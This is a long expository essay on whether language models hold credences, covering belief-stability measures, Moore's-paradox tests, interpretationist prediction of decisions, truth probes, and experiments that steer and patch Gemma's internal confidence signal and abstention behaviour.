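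Their measure pairs a claim the model believes with each of the other claims the model doesn't reject. The belief's stability is the proportion of those claims that leave its probability above the model's threshold for belief. If there are 200 such claims and 176 of them leave the probability above the threshold, the belief's stability is 0.88.

That was the typical score for statements about the locations of cities in a test of 12 models. Definitions of words scored 0.74 and the medical uses of drugs 0.71. Dies and colleagues used a trained probe to extract the probabilities from the models' activations, so the scores depend on whether the probe measures belief. To check the scores against behaviour, they matched beliefs that had the same probability and repeatedly challenged the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83% of the combinations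 of model and subject.

This result suggests that a model's response to pressure depends on more than the probability of a single claim. The word "confident" therefore needs care, because it can describe a high credence or a firm one. A chatbot may give an answer a 95% chance of being right and still abandon it as soon as the user objects.

### "It's raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could easily be true, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It can rain without my believing it, but I can't sensibly say so at the time. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents you as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief.

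A system that makes assertions in the full sense should respect this connection between what it says and what it believes. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models' judgements reflect it. They built sentences like Moore's from 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked the models whether a speaker who said them made sense. The models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models accept them more.

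The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". This is sensible, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit you to it. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 without it, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

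But Zheng and colleagues found little sign that the models reached these verdicts by thinking about what Robin believes. They asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind could lead a speaker to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. Some models named Moore in their reasoning and applied a remembered rule. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

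These questions were about Robin. To test the model's own confidence, we could ask it a question in one conversation and, in another, ask how likely its answer is to be right. If it flatly asserts that Sydney is Australia's capital in one and gives that answer a 20% chance of being right in the other, its assertion doesn't express its credence, even if it can explain Moore's paradox perfectly.

### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

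Interpretationists hold that a system whose answers and actions fit together well enough needs nothing more to have beliefs. Daniel Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. You could try to predict its next move from its circuits or program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way.

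David Lewis asked a related question in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). If we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl, how could we work out what he believes and wants? Lewis answered, roughly, that we should look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of Karl as a largely rational person, given his experience and actions.

Unlike Savage's theorem, interpretationism doesn't require perfectly orderly preferences, so an agent can have credences even if it sometimes makes mistakes. But "reliably predict" is vague, and until recently people mostly used selected examples to argue about language models.

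### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) made the interpretationist idea measurable by asking whether one number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could predict many different answers about the same case.

They used three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments.

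1. For each case, the researchers put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
2. Most of the decisions came in equivalent versions. The model might have to screen the patient if the risk was at least a third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, or decide whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. An agent that maximises its average payoff should say yes to all three whenever its credence is above one third.
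3. They assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that all 16 answers depend on z and otherwise only on chance.
4. They used some of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on z.
5. For new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

The formula for a decision has two adjustable numbers, a and b, with b above zero:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

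Suppose a is 2.77 and b is 4. The model will recommend screening 94% of the time if z is 0.5, but only 6% of the time if z is 0.2. It acts as if it screens anyone whose risk is above a third. If a is 0.35 and b is 0.5, the tipping point is about the same, but the model will recommend screening 59% of the time when z is 0.5 and 42% when z is 0.2, so the hidden number hardly matters.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored the predictions mainly by how often they put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, whether the researchers predicted decisions from probabilities or the reverse. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

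For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers estimated the formula on two subjects and tested it on the third, or left out one phrasing of the decision. Weaker models often changed their decisions when an equivalent question mentioned a bet. Their answers still tended to rise and fall together, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities.

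They also found that a capable model's stated probability was a good summary of its other answers. For the best models, that number alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers the worry that a chatbot's percentages are empty, because an empty number wouldn't predict decisions in separate conversations. But the percentages were about patients, players and experiments, whereas decision confidence requires an estimate of whether the model's own answer is right.

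The hidden number depended on the model's written reasoning as well as its weights. In a further test, the researchers had two models each reason about a case in five different ways, then sampled several answers after each. About half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning it had just written. A statement about what "the model" believes may therefore be true of one run and false of another.

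### Belief, quasi-belief and in-between cases

Philosophers who agree on how a model behaves draw different conclusions from that behaviour, and Cappelen and Dever draw the strongest. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which knows, believes and wants things. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They argue that mental states come in networks, so a system that understands and answers questions must also have beliefs and aims.

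A sceptic will reply that "ChatGPT understands us" is the claim in dispute, not an observation. Cappelen and Dever can answer that we judge whether people understand us in the same way, without checking their brains first. That is true, but for people we have other evidence, including our own case and the similarity of their brains to ours. The argument also establishes less about confidence than about belief, since understanding a question doesn't require a numerical degree of belief in the answer.

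Interpretationists attribute belief on the basis of predictable behaviour, but Chalmers attributes only quasi-belief. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the best models have quasi-credences, at least in decisions like these, but they don't settle whether the models also have credences.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a third view, that believing something means having a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever inside the believer produces it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when she wants one, say "yes" if you ask whether there is any, infer that she doesn't need to go to the shop, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty.

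People can have only part of the pattern. For example, a woman might read that a bridge is closed, tell a colleague about it, and still drive to the bridge the next morning out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone like her believes the bridge is closed, and that it is most accurate to describe what she is and isn't disposed to do.

This seems a sensible way to describe the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study, which had some of the dispositions but lost others when the question mentioned a bet. Even the best models may be in-between cases on this view, because we have no good evidence that they would *feel* surprised by anything. But the view also makes the dispute less important, since someone who already knows which decisions a model will make and when its answers will change may learn little more from being told that it "really" believes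 something.

### Is predictability too cheap?

One objection is that we can predict many things that have no beliefs, such as the tides. We can also fit one number to almost any behaviour if the formula is flexible enough. For instance, we could write a model's 13 decisions as the digits of a decimal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and then "predict" all of them from that number.

Smolin and Wilder designed their test to exclude this trick. In their formula, a higher z can only make "yes" more likely, and they had to work out z without seeing the answers they were predicting. A system that always gave the same answer would also fail, because there would be no differences between cases to predict. Passing the test is therefore harder than ordinary curve-fitting, and the weaker models partly failed.

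Block's lookup table is a more serious problem, because it would get the same score as the model it copies. Interpretationists and people who care only about dispositions both seem bound to say that the table has beliefs. People who find this absurd can still use the test as evidence about real models, which are too small to work like the table, so something in them must connect the cases.

That something needn't be a single estimate, however. A model might have one mechanism that produces probabilities and another that makes decisions, both responding to the patient's age and diabetes. Their outputs would then rise and fall together even though neither used the other. The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering, so it might have written a fresh estimate each time and acted on that. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from what the models wrote, and any of these possibilities could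 produce the same z.

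## Look for a confidence signal inside the model

To find out whether a single estimate underlies a model's answers, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They need to find a signal in them that varies with how likely an answer is to be right, then change that signal to see whether the model behaves differently.

### What a probe can show

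Researchers usually look for a confidence signal with a trained probe. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a truth probe, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and adjust the probe's weights until the true ones score near 1 and the false ones near 0. They then test the probe on new statements.

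A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a forester can tell from a tree's rings which years were dry, but the tree doesn't use that information.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) explains why a model might keep track of truth. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception, but after "The Earth orbits the sun", they are more likely to move on to other planets. A model that can distinguish true statements from false ones will therefore predict the next words better.

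To look for this information, they collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject.

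At each model's best layer, the probes averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two small models from Meta, where guessing would give 50%. (A layer is one of the blocks that the text's vectors pass through in turn.) When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a few examples and compared its probabilities for "true" and "false", it scored only about 54%. So OPT's activations contained information about truth that its answers hardly showed.

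The probes' scores reflected more than how probable a sentence was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. But the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

Decision confidence concerns a system's own answers, so a further test on 245 statements written by OPT itself is more relevant. The probes were only 56–64% accurate on these statements, depending on the layer. Adjusting the score above which a statement counted as true raised the best accuracy to 71%.

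### Probes that learned something else

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had already found that such probes fail on negated sentences in a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Probes trained only on sentences without negations classified just 37–41% of negated scientific facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would make this kind of mistake, because adding "not" turns a true statement into a false one.

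They also tested a method that Collin Burns and his colleagues had introduced in 2022, which doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. The probe receives a statement and its negation and gives them scores p and q. Training reduces this loss:

loss = (1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

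Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In the model's last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences an average of 0.035, although about half of each kind were true.

Even if this method found truth, its scores wouldn't be credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. A probe that outputs those numbers has a loss of 0.16, but one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

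Probes trained on labelled statements have a different problem, which is that a probe's score might be an accurate forecast based on the model's activations without being the model's own belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, and he doesn't invest according to them.

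They exclude such cases by requiring that the model use the information, which is also one of the four conditions they list later. They also adopt Harding's 2023 condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. For confidence, this means that the signal can be high when the answer is false, since otherwise a model could never be overconfident.

Later probes did better with simple statements. In 2024, *Truth is Universal* reported a classifier that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the statements and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. In a 2026 paper cited by *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling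 knowledge. If so, a probe might distinguish a remembered answer from an invented one but miss a misconception that the model remembers well.

Researchers can also train a probe to detect uncertainty instead of truth. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and his colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, from a single run instead of several. The probes worked even on activations from before the first word of the answer. So a single run contains information about this variation, although the result doesn't show whether the model uses it.

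### Is a credence the best explanation?

Keeling and Street considered probes when they asked in 2024 whether language models have credences. They set aside models' reports about themselves, because training teaches models to imitate human language. Instead, they looked for an inference to the best explanation, the kind we make when we conclude from droppings and chewed cereal boxes that there are mice in the kitchen.

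Keeling and Street give the example of a model that moves through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. The model may be able to do this because it has credences, or degrees of confidence, about where things are, or it may only have picked up statistical patterns in text that are good enough for the task. Keeling and Street think that credences are a possible explanation of such abilities, but that showing they are the best one would take more work.

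Keeling and Street accept that probes make it more plausible that language models have credences, since a model whose activations carry information about truth might have attitudes to propositions. However, those attitudes needn't be beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from them. And if the attitudes were beliefs, they might not come in degrees, as credences must. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

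The example of desires is far-fetched, but like the uncle, it shows that reading a state accurately doesn't tell us what role the state plays. Researchers can learn more about its role by changing the state.

### Two hypotheses about a stated rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this for the ratings that models give when asked how sure they are. They compared two hypotheses:

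- Computed on request: the model works out its confidence only when someone asks for a rating, by considering the question and answer at that point.
- Computed and stored: the model estimates whether the answer is right as it produces the answer, stores the estimate, and retrieves it if someone asks.

The same question arises for people. If you ask a friend who directed *Fight Club* and then ask how sure she is, she might think about her confidence for the first time, or she might report how sure she already felt when she answered.

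Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers also tested Gemma on maths problems (BigMath) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They repeated the main experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

Gemma first answered the questions. For each one, it then received a new prompt containing, in order, the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating without writing out any reasoning. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

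The design depends on the request for a rating coming after the answer in the prompt. In these models, the vector for each token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so Gemma can't have any information about the request when it processes the line break after the answer. If something at the line break determines the rating, Gemma must have computed it before it processed the request.

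### Steering the signal

The first experiment was activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations for other questions, at one token and one layer at a time:

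new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. If Gemma computed its confidence only on request, the line break might hold information about the answer, but there would be no confidence there to steer. Steering also worked at the final colon, where the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. We would expect this pattern if Gemma stored an estimate at the line break and later moved it to the colon to produce the rating.

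Kumaran and colleagues could also train probes to read Gemma's confidence at the token immediately after the line break and at an earlier colon in the instructions, but steering at those positions had no effect.

### Restoring, removing and swapping it

In the second experiment, activation patching, the researchers chose answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the vectors for the answer's words with averages from other questions. This removed the information about what the answer was, and Gemma's ratings dropped to "No chance". The researchers then put back the original activations at one position in one layer, leaving the averages in place for the answer's words.

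Repairing the line break in layer 25 restored 24.3% of the lost confidence, whereas repairing the next token restored none. A rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, for example, would recover to about 0.27. If Gemma worked out the rating at the end by looking back at the answer, repairing the line break shouldn't have helped. Repairing the final colon in a late layer restored almost all the lost confidence, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from the activations there.

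Patching tests whether the line break holds enough information to affect the rating. To test whether the rating depends on that information, the researchers used activation noising. They left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. If Gemma computed confidence only on request, this should have made no difference. Instead, it partly disrupted the ratings, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect.

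These results could also arise if the line break only records the answer's content, such as that it names a film director, and Gemma uses that record to compute a rating later. To test this, the researchers swapped the activations at the line break between questions. For instance, they might take the activations from the line break after a doubtful answer about a medieval bishop and insert them at the line break after a confident answer about the capital of Australia.

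Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a doubtful answer lowered the rating of a confident one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a doubtful one. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between two confident answers or two doubtful ones, and the researchers had matched the questions and answers for length. If the line break held only content, the swapped-in activations should have disturbed the rating in much the same way whether they came from a confident or a doubtful answer. The effect also carried over to questions about different subjects, which makes this the best evidence in the study that the line break holds something like confidence.

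### Tracing the route

Models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention between some of the tokens to find out where the rating comes from. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, and counted how often the rating changed:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
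| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | up to about 21% |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% |

If Gemma computed its confidence at the final colon directly from the question and answer, the first of these should have had the largest effect, but it had no more effect than the control. The last two results suggest that information moves from the answer to the line break, and then from the line break to the colon. Blocking the first step mattered most in layers 22 to 28 and blocking the second mattered most in layers 30 to 36, which fits that order.

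With the original, longer prompt, stopping the colon from reading the line break had no effect. That prompt's instructions contain over a hundred tokens, and Kumaran and colleagues think the information travels through some of them instead. When they stopped *every* later token from reading the line break, 20% of the ratings changed.

They conclude that their experiments rule out computing confidence on request, which seems slightly too strong. In another test with the longer prompt, they stopped all later tokens from reading the answer, and 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break read it, 40% changed. So the line break matters a lot, but other tokens must also take information from the answer that affects the rating. The researchers themselves call the stored estimate the main route, but not necessarily the only one.

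### More than the output probabilities

A stored estimate might only summarize the output probabilities. Gemma could store the probability of 0.97 it gave "Fincher" and later convert that into "Almost certain".

To test this, the researchers measured how much of the variation in Gemma's ratings they could predict. Predicting every rating exactly would score 100%, and always guessing the average would score 0%. They used six summaries of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens: the mean, the lowest, the highest, how much they varied, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variation. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

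So Gemma's ratings reflect something that these six summaries miss. But the summaries don't cover everything in the output probabilities. They describe only the answer Gemma gave, not the alternatives it might have given, and they don't include semantic entropy. Some of the missing 38% might come from how much Gemma's answers would vary in meaning from run to run.

The extra information also didn't make the ratings more useful for detecting mistakes. The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the ratings. A person's confidence can likewise be less accurate because it depends on factors other than the evidence, such as their mood.

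### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about people and animals. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal as the decision. In the formula that Lak and his colleagues used for their rats, for example, a single impression of the smell determines both which port the rat chooses and how long it should wait. Such a rat always chooses the side its evidence favours, so it might feel unsure, but its confidence can never fall below 50%, which would mean thinking it had probably chosen wrongly.

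On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the decision, which draws on partly different information. This makes it possible to notice mistakes. For example, a typist may know she has hit the wrong key before she looks at the screen.

For a language model, a first-order account would say that a stated rating is a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer. The 38% counts against this. Kumaran and colleagues add evidence from the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and noising at that colon had no effect on the ratings. A probe could predict about 20% of the variation in ratings from the activations there, compared with about 75% from the line break. (The 75% comes from a separate fit with different settings, and isn't comparable with the 38%.)

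The researchers therefore favour a second-order account, in which Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question after producing it. Their results point that way, but the evidence would be stronger if the ratings caught errors that the output probabilities missed, and we can't tell from the AUROC figures whether they did. A good test would be whether the two measures together predict mistakes better than the probabilities alone.

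A second-order evaluation can also be biased. People often become more confident in an option because they have chosen it, and the researchers cite evidence of a similar bias in language models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer rose when they moved the answer from the user's message to the assistant's, which may be a related effect.

### How far the results reach

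The researchers got broadly similar results with numerical ratings, with the other two sets of questions and with Qwen, though steering had a weaker effect on Qwen. Magistral, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the line break, but noising had no effect there. Magistral's confidence became easier to read with probes as its reasoning went on, so the model may have held other copies of the information. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few doubtful answers to study.

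Three models with at most 27 billion parameters are a small sample, and the leading chatbots of late 2026 may work differently. Most of the experiments also produced only partial effects. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is normal, because models tend to produce a behaviour through several overlapping mechanisms.

All six researchers disclose in the paper that they work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. The main risk is that this inclines them to read the results as evidence of a sophisticated model. But anyone can download the three models and repeat the experiments, which isn't possible with most commercial chatbots.

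Changing activations can push a model into a state that it would never reach by itself, and we can then learn little from its behaviour about how it normally works. By the researchers' own figures, the stronger steering went slightly outside the natural range, although they say their changes stayed within it. The steered activations had a similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the originals, while activations for different questions were usually at least 0.998 similar to each other. Leaving the natural range probably doesn't explain the results, because equally large changes at the next token had no effect on the ratings.

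It is also unclear how automatic the estimate is. The prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see a question and an answer it had given before. Gemma reached the line break before reading any request for a rating, but this introduction, which an ordinary conversation wouldn't include, may have led it to evaluate the answer. The researchers didn't try small changes to the wording or tell Gemma to respond as a confident or hesitant person, so we don't know whether a persona changes the stored estimate or only the rating Gemma gives.

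Even with these limits, the study partly answers the worry that a stated rating reports nothing. A state inside the model helped cause the rating, so the rating can be a report of that state. The study doesn't settle where the state came from. Gemma might have learned to estimate how sure a human writer would be of such an answer, and stored that estimate.

The results also bear on both gaps that Keeling and Street found in the evidence from probes. Steering could raise or lower the ratings by different amounts, so the state seems to come in degrees. The state also determines how sure the model says it is, which we would expect of confidence but not of desire. But it concerns an answer the model has already given, so it is a better candidate for decision confidence than for a credence about, say, Australia.

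So far, though, the experiments connect this signal only to what the model writes when someone asks for a rating. The rats' confidence changed how long they would wait for water. A comparable test for a language model is whether the signal affects its decision to answer a question or decline.

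## Test whether the model uses the signal

A confidence signal in a language model could be accurate and coherent, and even determine the rating that the model gives on request, but affect nothing else. An employee can similarly fill in a risk form accurately every week and never use it to make a decision. On the mentalist account, a credence helps to cause what an agent does, so use is the hardest of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to meet. To test for use, researchers need to change the signal and see whether this changes a decision that the model makes without reporting its confidence.

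One such decision is abstention, which means declining to answer when that is an option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, in four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, and separately asked it to rate that choice in words.
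2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it chose among the five options.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a certain threshold, which they varied.

Before using the probabilities from Phase 1, the researchers calibrated them on a different set of 1,000 questions by raising the temperature.

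### When the models chose to abstain

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in Phase 2. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. DeepSeek abstained on 82.0%, and its accuracy rose from 67.7% to 76.7%. Both models tended to skip questions they would have got wrong, though far from perfectly.

To find out what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted this formula to each model's choices:

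log-odds of abstaining = a − b × confidence − c × ease

Confidence is the calibrated probability from Phase 1. Ease is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, and it averaged 0.66. For Gemma, a was 2.69, b was 5.57 and c was 0.84, so for a question of average ease:

log-odds of abstaining = 2.14 − 5.57 × confidence

Gemma would abstain about 61% of the time at 30% confidence, but only about 23% of the time at 60% confidence. It would be equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.4% confidence, where the log-odds are zero (2.14 ÷ 5.57). The researchers call this Gemma's implicit threshold. The threshold was 67.5% for Qwen and 74.2% for DeepSeek. They report about 77% for GPT-4o, but their published coefficients for a version that uses only confidence imply about 56%, so GPT-4o's threshold is less certain.

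An implicit threshold doesn't have to be a number stored in the model. We could work out the temperature at which half the people in a city wear coats, even if none of them had a particular temperature in mind.

The researchers also checked whether something other than confidence could explain the choices. They measured how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia, and summarised each question's topic and wording. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. But a formula using confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means that it fits no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 means that it fits perfectly. GPT-4o's choices therefore depended mostly on other factors or chance.

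The wording of Phase 2 also makes abstention ambiguous. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. Choosing option 5 could therefore mean "none of these is right" instead of "I'm not sure". Phase 4 avoids this problem because option 5 there meant asking a better-informed model for help.

The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. With about 40 abstentions, they would have had little to analyse. But a model that hardly ever abstains may have a confidence signal that it doesn't use, and a test of use should be able to detect that. The results therefore apply to models that abstain fairly often when they can, not to language models in general.

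### Steering Gemma towards an answer

Phase 3 tested cause and effect directly. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin by subtracting Gemma's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer. They built a steering direction by contrasting 25 high-margin questions with 25 low-margin ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, and applied it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

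Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Steering with a direction built from 50 questions thus changed Gemma's decisions on hundreds of others. By contrast, changing one row of Block's lookup table would affect only one text.

The direction might represent a general tendency to answer rather than confidence. In the high-margin group, Gemma gave its best answer an average of 0.64 and abstention (option 5) 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed both in how confident Gemma was in an answer and in how strongly it favored abstaining. Adding a general tendency to answer would reduce abstention without increasing Gemma's confidence in any answer.

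The researchers tried to find out how steering worked with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. (If a drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes, we can estimate how much of the benefit comes from the lower pressure.) They considered two steps:

- Confidence redistribution: the change in Gemma's confidence in its best answer, minus the change in its confidence in abstaining.
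- Policy shift: a change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

The first accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the first step includes the probability of option 5. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 had a higher probability than its best answer. A measure based on the gap between those two probabilities is bound to predict abstention well, whatever changed the gap.

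Suppose Gemma assigns a probability of 0.37 to its best answer, 0.38 to the other three answers combined and 0.25 to abstention (option 5). If steering only lowered the logit for abstention by 1, softmax would raise the best answer to 0.44 and reduce abstention to 0.11. The analysis would count this as a large redistribution of confidence, even though the best answer's probability relative to the other three would be unchanged.

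The Phase 1 measurements resolve part of the objection. They predicted abstention in all four models, and they came from a prompt with no option 5, so a leaning for or against that option can't have affected them. But the researchers didn't alter anything in Phase 1, so this evidence is only a correlation. The steering experiment shows cause and effect, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was confidence alone.

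Another result offers the objector more support. Gemma's activations just before its answer in Phase 1 predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers had accounted for its calibrated probability and its verbal rating. The remaining information about correctness didn't predict abstention (0.51, about chance), so this signal wasn't hidden knowledge of the right answer. The researchers don't know what it is, but it could be a readiness to answer.

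### Telling the model when to abstain

In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to judge silently how likely they were to be right, and to answer only if that likelihood was above a certain threshold. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Raising it made the models abstain more often, and at any given threshold, a model was more likely to abstain if its confidence in Phase 1 had been low.

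From these choices we can calculate the instructed threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o it is roughly:

break-even threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would break even at 80%, and its break-even threshold would rise by one point for each extra point of confidence.

| Model | Break-even threshold at 80% confidence | Rise per extra point of confidence |
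|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 |

All four models were too cautious at this level of confidence, and only DeepSeek came close to following the instruction. The mismatch may partly come from the measurement, because the researchers compared the threshold with a probability they had calibrated themselves. GPT-4o's own confidence might be lower than that probability.

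Gemma needed a different prompt because, with the original one, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way weakens the evidence that Gemma normally follows such instructions, but it doesn't explain why Gemma's earlier confidence also predicted its choices.

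The results also don't show that a model compares its confidence with the threshold. The same formula would fit if high confidence pushed the model towards answering and a high threshold separately pushed it towards abstaining.

### Confidence or readiness to commit?

The models' verbal ratings also predicted abstention, even after accounting for the calibrated probabilities. Adding the ratings to the Phase 2 formula raised its pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064, depending on the model. But the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the calibrated probabilities. Gemma's ratings were barely better than chance at this, but they predicted abstention better than its calibrated probabilities did.

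Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studies this puzzle in eight models, four of which reason at length before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence in the answer. Later it saw the answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For the calibrated probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ. Kumaran concludes that a stated rating is better understood as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

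The gap alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a woman cancels a picnic whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 40%. Her estimate predicts her cancellations perfectly and the rain imperfectly, but it is still an estimate of rain. Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from the ratings whatever the calibrated probabilities could predict. In the four models that don't reason at length, the remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

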